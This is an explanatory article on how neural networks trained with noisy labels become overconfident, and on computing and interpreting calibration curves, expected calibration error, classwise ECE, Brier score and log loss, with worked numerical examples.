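# Overconfidence of large neural networks trained on noisy labels, and how calibration curves and expected calibration error measure it

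## Noisy labels and networks that fit them exactly

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from a training set, a collection of examples, each with a label naming its class. Large training sets usually contain some wrong labels, and wrong or random labels are called "label noise". A network with enough parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) can fit all the labels, including the wrong ones. It then tends to be overconfident on new data, meaning that it gives probabilities close to 1 to predictions that are right much less often than that.

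### From logits to probabilities

Suppose there are K classes. For each input the network computes K numbers, one per class, which can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. These are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, here the first, and its confidence is that probability, 0.67. Multiplying all three logits by ten does not change the prediction but raises the confidence above 0.9999. A network can therefore become far more confident without any change in its accuracy.

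Training changes the parameters step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's output matches the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one example is $-\log \hat p_y$, where y is the label in the data. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the label is the first class and 2.41 if it is the third. The loss approaches zero only as the predicted probability of the label approaches 1.

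Cross-entropy loss does not itself favour overconfidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cite the standard result in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that expected cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities of the labels. But this result concerns the average over all possible data, and a real training set is finite. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the guarantee holds in the limit of infinite data.

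### Kinds of label noise

Having experts label millions of examples costs too much, so builders of large datasets use cheaper substitutes. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, name two common ones: paying non-experts to label examples, and labelling the images returned by a search engine with the search keyword. Both produce errors. An example's clean label is its label before corruption, and its noisy label is the one in the dataset. The two agree for most examples.

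The simplest model of label errors is symmetric noise. At rate e, each label has probability e of being replaced by one of the other K−1 classes, all equally likely. Experimenters like it because they can add it to a clean dataset at any rate they choose. Some draw the replacement from all K classes instead, so it sometimes matches the clean label. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, note that the expected share of wrong labels is then only e(K−1)/K. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 40% then makes 36% of the labels wrong on average.

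Real labelling mistakes are less evenly spread across the classes. In class-dependent noise, the probability of each error depends on the true class. To simulate this noise on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, Patrini and colleagues relabelled some trucks as automobiles, some birds as airplanes, some deer as horses, some cats as dogs and some dogs as cats.

The noise transition matrix T describes both kinds. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of clean class i carries the noisy label j, so every row sums to 1. For three classes and symmetric noise at rate 0.3 it looks like this:

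| Clean class | Noisy label: cat | Noisy label: dog | Noisy label: truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Truck | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

In input-dependent noise, the matrix of mislabeling probabilities varies from one input to the next, because people are more likely to mislabel a blurred photo of a cat than a sharp one. Errors in human labels depend on the input in this way. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) examines CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets with labels from human annotators, and attributes their errors largely to misleading or ambiguous images.

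Even with perfect labelling, an input does not always determine its class. The clean posterior $\eta(x)$ lists the true probability of each clean label given the input $x$, and the noisy posterior $\eta^n(x)$ lists the same for each noisy label. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, relate the two by $\eta^n(x) = T(x)^\top \eta(x)$, where $T(x)$ contains the probability that each clean label is recorded as each noisy label. The equation adds up the ways in which each noisy label can arise.

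A blurred photograph might have a clean posterior of 0.8 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0 for truck. Under the matrix above, its noisy label is "cat" with probability 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.59, "dog" with probability 0.26 and "truck" with probability 0.15. The noise brings the probabilities closer together but does not change their order.

Class-dependent noise can also change which class is most probable. If annotators label 40% of cats as dogs and make no other mistakes, the same photograph has a noisy posterior of 0.48 for cat and 0.52 for dog, even though most cats are still labeled correctly. Feng and colleagues show that such reversals require some uncertainty in the clean posterior. If every input belongs to one class with certainty, and the most common label for each class is the correct one, the noise doesn't change the most probable class.

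Patrini and colleagues observe that a network trained on noisy labels with the ordinary loss learns to predict the noisy labels. With unlimited data, under the symmetric noise, it would give the photograph a probability of 0.59 for cat, compared with 0.8 under clean labels. Both figures are well below 1, and which one is correct depends on whether the probabilities are meant to predict noisy or clean labels.

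### Overparameterisation and interpolation

A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit every training label, whatever the labels are. Interpolation here means that the predicted class matches the noisy label on every training example, including those with wrong labels, and a model that does this is an interpolator. This definition doesn't fix the predicted probabilities. In a two-class problem, a model interpolates whether it gives each training label a probability of 0.51 or 0.9999.

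*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made the phenomenon famous by training standard networks on CIFAR-10 with all the training labels replaced by random ones. A small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training set but 9.78% on test images, about chance for ten classes. The same training settings worked for true and random labels, and training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels without retuning.

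Real datasets are more likely to have some wrong labels than entirely random ones. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of random labels on CIFAR-10 from none to all, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level. Test error rose steadily towards 90% as the noise increased, so the networks had learned whatever signal remained in the labels and memorised the rest.

The same paper proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can represent any labelling of n points in d dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 parameters would be enough to fit any labelling of them. The Inception network had sixteen times that many.

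A network that can represent a set of labels may still fail to learn them in training. AlexNet, one of the networks in the study, failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), although Inception still fitted them. The architecture can also make an exact fit impossible. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on modular addition, where (a, b) and (b, a) have the same correct answer. A network whose output does not depend on the order of its two inputs cannot fit random labels that differ between the two orders, however wide it is.

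### General patterns first, wrong labels later

Networks usually fit correct labels faster than wrong ones. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) put random labels on 20% to 80% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before training accuracy was high, and then fell. The networks learned simple, general patterns first and memorised the noise afterwards.

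The two phases are clearest in the training examples with wrong labels. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer network. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it switched to their wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes followed memorisation in much simpler networks on MNIST. As the networks fitted more of the wrong labels, their predictions on the training digits carried more information about those labels. On held-out digits, given new wrong labels drawn in the same way, the predictions carried almost no information about the wrong labels, so what the networks had memorised was specific to the training examples.

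Liu and colleagues explain why networks fit correct labels before wrong ones by looking at how much each example contributes to the gradient. Under cross-entropy, this contribution is proportional to the difference between the network's probabilities and the label. At the start of training, that difference is about the same size for every example, so the correctly labelled majority determines how the parameters change. Once the network has learned the general pattern, the difference has nearly vanished for correctly labelled examples and grown for mislabelled ones. The mislabelled examples then contribute most of the gradient, and the network starts to fit them.

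The same study proves that both phases can occur without a deep network, in a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points, provided the points have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples.

Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, but there are exceptions. Liu and Lu found that networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster at the very start of training, both on modular arithmetic and on MNIST. They computed each update from the whole training set in both experiments, and suggest that each wrong label can then affect the parameters more than each correct one. The kind of noise also matters. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* reports that networks memorise human errors more easily than synthetic errors at the same noise rate, which makes sense if people tend to mislabel images that resemble the wrong class.

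Memorising noisy labels may not always reduce accuracy. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 2,800 images of each and 1,400 images of automobiles with random labels. In smaller or shallower networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the network fitted the automobiles. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and lost little afterwards. The pattern was the same when the researchers gave the random labels to cats and dogs instead.

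A network may also retain the general rule even when its outputs don't reflect it. Liu and Lu trained a network on data with 80% wrong labels, then kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights. The resulting network answered new sums almost perfectly. Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs*, likewise report that two-layer networks can memorise noise without much distortion of their first-layer weights. A network can therefore fit noisy labels exactly and still have good accuracy, at least in some settings. But accuracy measures only whether answers are right, so an accurate network can still have badly miscalibrated probabilities.

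### Calibration and the networks of 2017

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a well-calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8, and an overconfident one is right on fewer.

In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that the image networks of the time were overconfident, while an older design was not. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error, a weighted average of the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet. The error grew with depth and width, with less weight decay, and with batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training. Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality"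 for any of these.

One of its training curves shows that in the last part of training, the ResNet's cross-entropy on test data rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network overfit in the probabilities it assigned but not in the class it chose.

Among later models, large networks are not necessarily overconfident. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate, including Vision Transformers, were also among the best calibrated. Larger models within a family still tended to be somewhat worse calibrated, but size did not explain the differences between families. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found several newer models underconfident.

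These comparisons are also weak evidence about the effect of label noise, since the models differ in many ways at once and nobody varied the share of wrong labels. Isolating that effect requires corrupting the labels by a known amount or using a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The narrower question is then how far a network's probabilities exceed its accuracy on new data after it has fitted noisy labels, and why.

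## How calibration curves and expected calibration error are computed

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, because a single prediction cannot show how far a network's probabilities exceed its accuracy. If a network assigns a probability of 0.7 that a photograph shows a cat, and it shows a dog, the probability may still have been correct, since three in ten such photographs should show something other than a cat. Measuring calibration therefore starts with choosing which predictions to group.

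### Three definitions of calibration

Top-class calibration is the kind described so far. It concerns only the class that the network predicts, $\hat y$, and the network's confidence, $\hat p_{\max}$. Among all inputs that receive confidence c, a fraction c of the predictions should be right:

$$P(Y = \hat y \mid \hat p_{\max} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

Classwise calibration concerns the probability of every class, taken one class at a time, whether or not the network predicts it. Among all inputs to which the network gives a probability of 0.2 for "dog", 20% should be dogs. In general:

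$$P(Y = k \mid \hat p_k = q) = q \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } q$$

Full multiclass calibration concerns the whole list of probabilities at once. Among all inputs that receive the list (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 70% should belong to the first class, 20% to the second and 10% to the third:

$$P(Y = k \mid \hat p = \mathbf q) = q_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every list } \mathbf q$$

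A network that meets this last condition meets the other two as well. But classwise calibration does not guarantee top-class calibration. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, show this with 40 inputs in three classes:

| Inputs | Probabilities for classes 1, 2, 3 | Inputs that belong to classes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
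| 10 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

The model gives class 1 a probability of 0.4 in the two middle rows, and 8 of those 20 inputs (40%) belong to class 1. The predicted and observed frequencies also match for every other class and probability, so the model is classwise calibrated. However, its confidence is 0.4 in the top two rows, where it predicts only 4 + 3 = 7 of 20 inputs (35%) correctly.

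Top-class calibration does not guarantee classwise calibration. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) applied temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one number, fitted on held-out data) to a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Afterwards the network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy, but its probabilities for two of the ten classes were systematically wrong in opposite directions, so adjusting that one number could not correct both.

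Full multiclass calibration is the hardest to check because checking it requires many inputs with nearly the same list of probabilities. With ten classes, most possible lists never occur in a test set. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) notes that a full diagram is possible only with four classes or fewer. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2021) observes that researchers almost never use the full multiclass definition in practice.

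The choice between the other two depends on how the probabilities will be used. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, give the example of a physician, who may care about the second or third most likely disease as well as the first. They also point out that top-class measurements leave out more when labels are noisy, because the recorded label is then more often a class that the network ranked second or third.

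### Expected calibration error on ten predictions

Networks rarely give exactly the same probability twice, so the usual method is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

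Here N is the number of predictions, $n_b$ the number in bin b, acc(b) the share of those that are right, and conf(b) their mean confidence. Suppose a network makes ten predictions:

| Confidence | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

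With five bins of equal width between 0 and 1, the two lowest bins are empty and the other three give:

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.50 | +0.45 | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 |

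The ECE is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.30.

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. This one has three points, at (0.50, 1.00), (0.70, 0.75) and (0.95, 0.50). A perfectly calibrated network would have all its points on the diagonal. A network is overconfident where its points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it.

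The method comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain.

The diagram can mislead in two ways. Some researchers plot each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the mean confidence. Silva Filho and colleagues show that this can move a calibrated model's point off the diagonal by up to half the bin's width. The diagram also usually omits the number of predictions in each bin, so two identical diagrams can have very different ECEs, as Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) note in *Calibrate*. If 80 of 100 predictions fell in the middle bin of the example and 10 in each of the others, the three points would not move, but the ECE would fall from 0.30 to 0.135.

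### Why ECE has no sign

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy over all predictions. In the example, mean confidence is 0.76 and accuracy is 0.70, so the gap is +0.06 and the network is slightly overconfident overall. The ECE is five times as large because, in the signed gap, underconfidence in the lower bins offsets most of the overconfidence in the top bin.

ECE can never be smaller than the absolute signed gap. The signed gap is the weighted sum of the differences in the bins, and the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

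$$\Bigl|\sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\bigr)\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_b \tfrac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\bigr| = \text{ECE}$$

The two are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions. They are also equal when there is only one bin.

ECE alone is not evidence of overconfidence, because taking absolute values removes the direction of the error. A network with confidence 0.8 on every prediction and accuracy 0.6 has an ECE of 0.2, and so does one with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.8. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports an ECE of 7.0% with a signed gap of +6.6 points, and an ECE of 6.4% with a signed gap of −4.6 points.

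Some authors report a signed version of ECE. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) defines it as accuracy minus confidence, the reverse of the signed gap, so a positive value means underconfidence. The number of bins doesn't affect it, because the signed differences always add up to the same total.

### Classwise ECE

To compute classwise ECE, one treats each class in turn as a yes-or-no question: is this input a dog or not? For class k, the N probabilities that the network gave to k go into bins. In each bin, one compares their mean with the share of inputs that belong to class k. The weighted average of the differences is the error for class k:

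$$\text{ECE}_k = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_{bk}}{N}\,\bigl|\text{freq}(b,k) - \text{prob}(b,k)\bigr|$$

Kull and colleagues then average these errors over the K classes:

$$\text{classwise ECE} = \frac{\text{ECE}_1 + \text{ECE}_2 + \dots + \text{ECE}_K}{K}$$

Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of class-k probabilities in bin b, prob(b,k) is their mean, and freq(b,k) is the observed frequency of class k among the corresponding inputs.

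Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 predictions, three classes and five bins. The classes have errors of 0.187, 0.147 and 0.202, which average to a classwise ECE of 0.179. The top-class ECE of the same predictions is 0.212. The two values are close here, but they can differ greatly when there are more classes.

### Building a class-averaged calibration curve

A class-averaged calibration curve shows all the classes in one plot. The term has no settled definition, and there are two ways to draw the curve. Both start from a list with one entry for each input and class. Each entry contains the probability the network gave that class, followed by 1 if the input belongs to the class or 0 if it doesn't. For example, a photograph of a cat with probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck produces the entries (0.7, 1), (0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0). A test set with N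 inputs and K classes produces N × K entries.

To average the curves:

1. Separate the entries by class.
2. Sort each class's entries into bins, and compute the mean probability and the observed frequency in each bin. This gives K curves.
3. In each bin, average the K curves, giving every class the same weight. A class with no entries in a bin drops out of the average there.

To pool the entries instead:

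1. Put the entries of all classes into a single set of bins.
2. Compute the mean probability and the observed frequency in each bin. This gives one curve directly.

Pooling corresponds to class-aggregated calibration in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021), which contrasts it with the more common top-class calibration. Top-class calibration uses only the largest entry for each input.

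The pooled frequency in a bin is also an average over the classes, but it weights each class by its number of entries there. The two constructions therefore agree in a bin if every class has the same number of entries in it, or if the classes' points coincide. They differ when some classes dominate a bin. Suppose the bin around 0.9 contains 90 entries for cat, of which 81 are cats, and 10 entries for dog, of which 5 are dogs. The averaged frequency is (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.70, far below the diagonal. The pooled frequency is 86/100 = 0.86, close to it. Such differences occur with datasets that have rare classes and with networks that predict some classes much more often than others.

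Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, prove that the calibration error computed class by class is always at least as large as the error computed with all classes pooled, provided that neither is divided by K. Nixon and colleagues published a "static calibration error" whose formula bins each class separately, but Kirsch and Gal identify it with the pooled error and note that the code differs from the published definition. A reader may therefore have to check the code to know which error a study used.

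### Reading the curve

An overconfident model's probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, so its calibration curve lies above the diagonal at low probabilities and below it at high ones. For example, classes given a probability of 0.02 might be correct 5% of the time, and classes given a probability of 0.9 might be correct only 70% of the time. An underconfident model's curve has the opposite pattern.

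In a pooled curve, the deviations from the diagonal, weighted by the number of entries in each bin, always sum to zero, even for a badly overconfident network. The probabilities for each input sum to 1 and each input belongs to exactly one class, so the mean probability and the observed frequency over the whole test set are both 1/K. If the curve is below the diagonal in some bins, it must be above it in others, so only the shape of the curve shows the direction of the error.

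An ordinary reliability diagram uses only the top class, so an overconfident network's curve can lie below the diagonal everywhere. The diagram also has no points to the left of 1/K, since the largest of K probabilities cannot be smaller than that.

### A model that is always certain

In the extreme case of overconfidence, a model gives its predicted class a probability of 1. Networks that have fitted noisy labels can come close to this.

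Suppose the model has accuracy A, each class has the same number of test inputs, the model predicts each class equally often, and errors are spread evenly over the classes. Of the N × K entries, N have probability 1, and a fraction A of these are correct. The other N(K−1) entries have probability 0. They include the true class of every input that the model got wrong, which makes N(1−A) entries. The curve therefore has just two occupied points:

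$$\Bigl(0,\ \frac{1-A}{K-1}\Bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad (1,\ A)$$

If a ten-class model is 80% accurate and assigns every class a probability of either 0 or 1, its calibration curve, pooled across classes, has two points, (0, 0.022) and (1, 0.8). A line between them is only a visual aid and doesn't represent any predictions.

The top-class ECE is 1 − A, since every prediction has confidence 1 and a fraction A are right. For classwise ECE, each wrong prediction counts twice: once for the class that the model wrongly gave a probability of 1, and once for the true class, to which it gave 0. Summed over the classes, the errors come to 2(1−A), and dividing by K gives

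$$\text{classwise ECE} = \frac{2(1-A)}{K}$$

This formula holds even if the classes are not balanced. With K = 10 and A = 0.8, the ECE is 0.20 and the classwise ECE is 0.04. With 100 classes and the same accuracy, the ECE would still be 0.20, but the classwise ECE would fall to 0.004. Kirsch and Gal do not divide by K, so their version would give 0.40 in both cases. The degree of overconfidence is the same in all these examples, so a classwise ECE is not comparable with a top-class ECE, or with a classwise ECE for a different number of classes.

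### Errors that cancel

Averaging over classes can hide errors. Suppose that among entries with a probability of 0.9, the cat entries are right 100% of the time and the dog entries 80%. With equal numbers of each, both constructions put the point at 0.9, on the diagonal, although both classes are off by 0.1. The temperature-scaled network of Kull and colleagues had such errors. Classwise ECE detects them because it takes the absolute value of each class's error before averaging.

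Errors can also cancel within a bin in any binned measure. If half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 88% of the time, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90. The bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every prediction's confidence is off by 0.10. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023) note in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* that fixed bins therefore give a lower bound on the true calibration error when data are unlimited.

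Cancellation can make a correction method look better than it is. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each probability with the accuracy found in its bin on held-out data. When Nixon and colleagues tested it on a network trained on ImageNet, ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error computed separately for each class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning corrects almost exactly the quantity that ECE measures, so a low ECE afterwards is weak evidence that the probabilities for individual classes are right.

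### Choosing the bins

Modern networks make most of their predictions with high confidence. Nixon and colleagues note that one or two bins then typically account for most of the ECE, while the rest are sparse. In a classwise or class-averaged curve, most entries are close to 0, because each input has at most one likely class and many unlikely ones. In both cases, the middle bins may be nearly empty. In a bin with ten entries and a true frequency of 0.5, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.16, so jaggedness in the middle of a curve may be due to chance. Error bars, or a histogram of the bin counts beneath the plot, show where the curve rests on too few entries to be reliable.

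One remedy is to use bins that contain equal numbers of predictions, instead of bins of equal width. The result is usually called adaptive ECE. Nixon and colleagues define a version over all the classes, the adaptive calibration error, with R bins for each class:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\text{freq}(r,k) - \text{prob}(r,k)\bigr|$$

The bins need no weights because they all have the same number of entries. When there are many classes, tiny probabilities still fill most of the bins, so Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001.

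The choice of bins can change the result considerably. For the ten predictions in the example:

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin | 0.06 |
| Two bins of five predictions each | 0.25 |
| Five bins of equal width | 0.30 |
| Ten bins of one prediction each | 0.47 |

The last value is useless as a measure of calibration. With one prediction per bin, accuracy is always 0 or 1, so the ECE can be zero only if every prediction is correct and made with complete certainty. Wide bins make ECE too small because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. ECE is too large when bins contain few predictions, because chance differences between accuracy and confidence add to it whether they are positive or negative. If a perfectly calibrated network makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, their accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.03 on average. With 10,000 predictions, the difference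 would be about 0.003. ECE therefore tends to fall as the test set grows, as Lane points out, even if the network stays the same.

To check whether an ECE is larger than a perfectly calibrated network would get by chance, one can draw artificial labels at random from the network's own probabilities and compute the ECE again. The network is perfectly calibrated for these labels by construction. Kull and colleagues did this 10,000 times for their temperature-scaled network. The artificial labels gave a higher ECE than the real ones in 1.7% of the draws, so they could not reject top-class calibration at their 1% significance level. They clearly rejected classwise calibration with the same test.

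Equal-count bins usually work better than equal-width bins. Lane cites evidence that they have less bias, and *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that they make the result less sensitive to the number of bins. But where predictions are scarce, an equal-count bin can become very wide, which hides any variation inside it. Xenopoulos and colleagues show a model that looks well calibrated with equal-count bins but poorly calibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width ones. Popordanoska and colleagues conclude that no choice of bins is best in every setting.

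Researchers don't agree on the number of bins either. Lane describes a study that chose the number by cross-validation (testing each choice on data held out from the fit) and found that 14 was best for 5,000 predictions. Lane takes this as a sign that the usual range of 10 to 20 is sensible. Posocco and Bonnefoy use the square root of the number of predictions, which would give about 71 bins for the same data. Comparisons between networks should at least use the same bins and test sets of the same size.

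Nixon and colleagues argue that ECE cannot properly evaluate recent calibration methods, since the ranking of the methods changes with the measure. Posocco and Bonnefoy blame the ways of estimating ECE but defend the underlying quantity, which follows directly from the definition of calibration and is easy to interpret. These positions are compatible, and the problem is most serious when differences are small. For example, different bins could reverse the order of two networks with ECEs of 2% and 3%. But on a test set of 10,000 images with 15 bins, chance adds at most about one or two percentage points, so it cannot explain an ECE of 20%.

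### What log loss and the Brier score add

A useless classifier can have perfect calibration. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a model gives each a probability of 0.1 for every input. Its confidence and accuracy are both 0.1, so its ECE and classwise ECE are both zero. Kull and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of reliability diagrams and ECE, and recommend reporting other measures alongside them.

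The usual ones are log loss and the Brier score. Log loss is the average cross-entropy on test data. The Brier score is the average of the squared differences between the probabilities and the label, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\hat p_{ik} - y_{ik}\bigr)^2$$

This version of the Brier score ranges from 0 to 2. Some authors divide it by 2 or by K, so Brier scores from different studies may not be comparable. The Brier score and cross-entropy are both computed without bins, and both are proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected values are best when a model gives the true probabilities.

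The Brier score and log loss are each the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss. Calibration loss measures how far the probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Refinement loss is the loss left after replacing the probabilities with those frequencies, and it is large when a model gives the same probabilities to inputs of different classes. In an example with ten inputs, Silva Filho and colleagues split a Brier score of 0.71 into 0.19 for calibration and 0.52 for refinement, and a log loss of 1.12 into 0.29 and 0.83.

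Three models, each classifying inputs into ten balanced classes, show how the measures differ. The first gives every class a probability of 0.1. The second has 80% accuracy and always gives its predicted class a probability of 1. The third makes the same predictions as the second but gives them a probability of 0.8 and splits the remaining 0.2 equally among the other nine classes. Its errors are also spread evenly across those nine classes.

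| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Classwise ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every class | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Always certain | 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.40 | infinite |
| Always 0.8 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.94 |

The Brier score and log loss can distinguish the useless model from the one that gives 0.8, but ECE cannot. But the Brier score is not very sensitive to overconfidence. The always-certain model scores only 0.04 worse than the calibrated one, because refinement loss makes up most of both models' scores. A network's poor Brier score may come from low accuracy, poor calibration or both, so the Brier score and log loss cannot replace ECE and the signed gap.

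Log loss is much more sensitive to confident errors, since a single wrong prediction made with certainty makes it infinite. It also responds to errors in small probabilities that barely affect ECE. If a class has a true frequency of 0.01 and the network gives it 0.001, the difference adds only 0.009 to the calibration error in that bin, but the network's log loss is higher by log 10, or 2.3, whenever the class occurs. This sensitivity is a weakness when the test labels contain mistakes. Lane warns that a few wrong labels can dominate the average, because a confident, correct prediction on a mislabeled example counts as a confident error.

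## Measuring calibration against clean or against noisy test labels

Wrong test labels distort measured accuracy as well as log loss, and therefore also the signed gap and ECE. The same predictions can be overconfident when measured against noisy test labels and calibrated or even underconfident when measured against clean ones.

### How noise changes the measured accuracy

Suppose a network has accuracy A on clean test labels, and symmetric noise at rate e then corrupts those labels. A prediction can match the noisy label in two ways. Either it is right and the noise leaves the label alone, or it is wrong and the noise happens to change the label to the class that the network predicted. A right prediction still matches with probability 1−e, and a wrong one comes to match with probability e/(K−1). The accuracy on noisy labels is therefore

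$$\tilde A = (1-e)A + \frac{e}{K-1}(1-A)$$

Penso's *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2025) shows that the formula applies to each confidence bin separately. The noise does not affect a bin's mean confidence, because that mean does not depend on the labels.

With ten classes and 20% noise, a bin whose confidence and clean accuracy are both 0.95 has a noisy accuracy of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.022 × 0.05 = 0.761. On the noisy labels, this perfectly calibrated bin looks 19 points overconfident. Now take a network that always predicts the clean label correctly, but with a confidence of only 0.8. That is exactly how often its predictions match the noisy label, so it is calibrated on noisy labels and 20 points underconfident on clean ones. The table adds two more cases with the same noise:

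| Confidence | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Signed gap, clean labels | Signed gap, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.644 | +0.20 | +0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.761 | 0 | +0.19 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.761 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.800 | −0.20 | 0 |

In the third row, the sign of the gap depends on which labels one uses. The amount that the noise adds to the signed gap is the difference between the two accuracies:

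$$A - \tilde A = \frac{e\,(KA-1)}{K-1}$$

This is zero for a network that guesses at random and e for one that is always right, so noisy test labels distort the results of accurate networks the most. They make any network that beats chance look more overconfident, or less underconfident, than it is on clean labels. ECE can rise or fall, because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. It rises from 0 to 0.19 in the second row and falls from 0.20 to 0 in the last.

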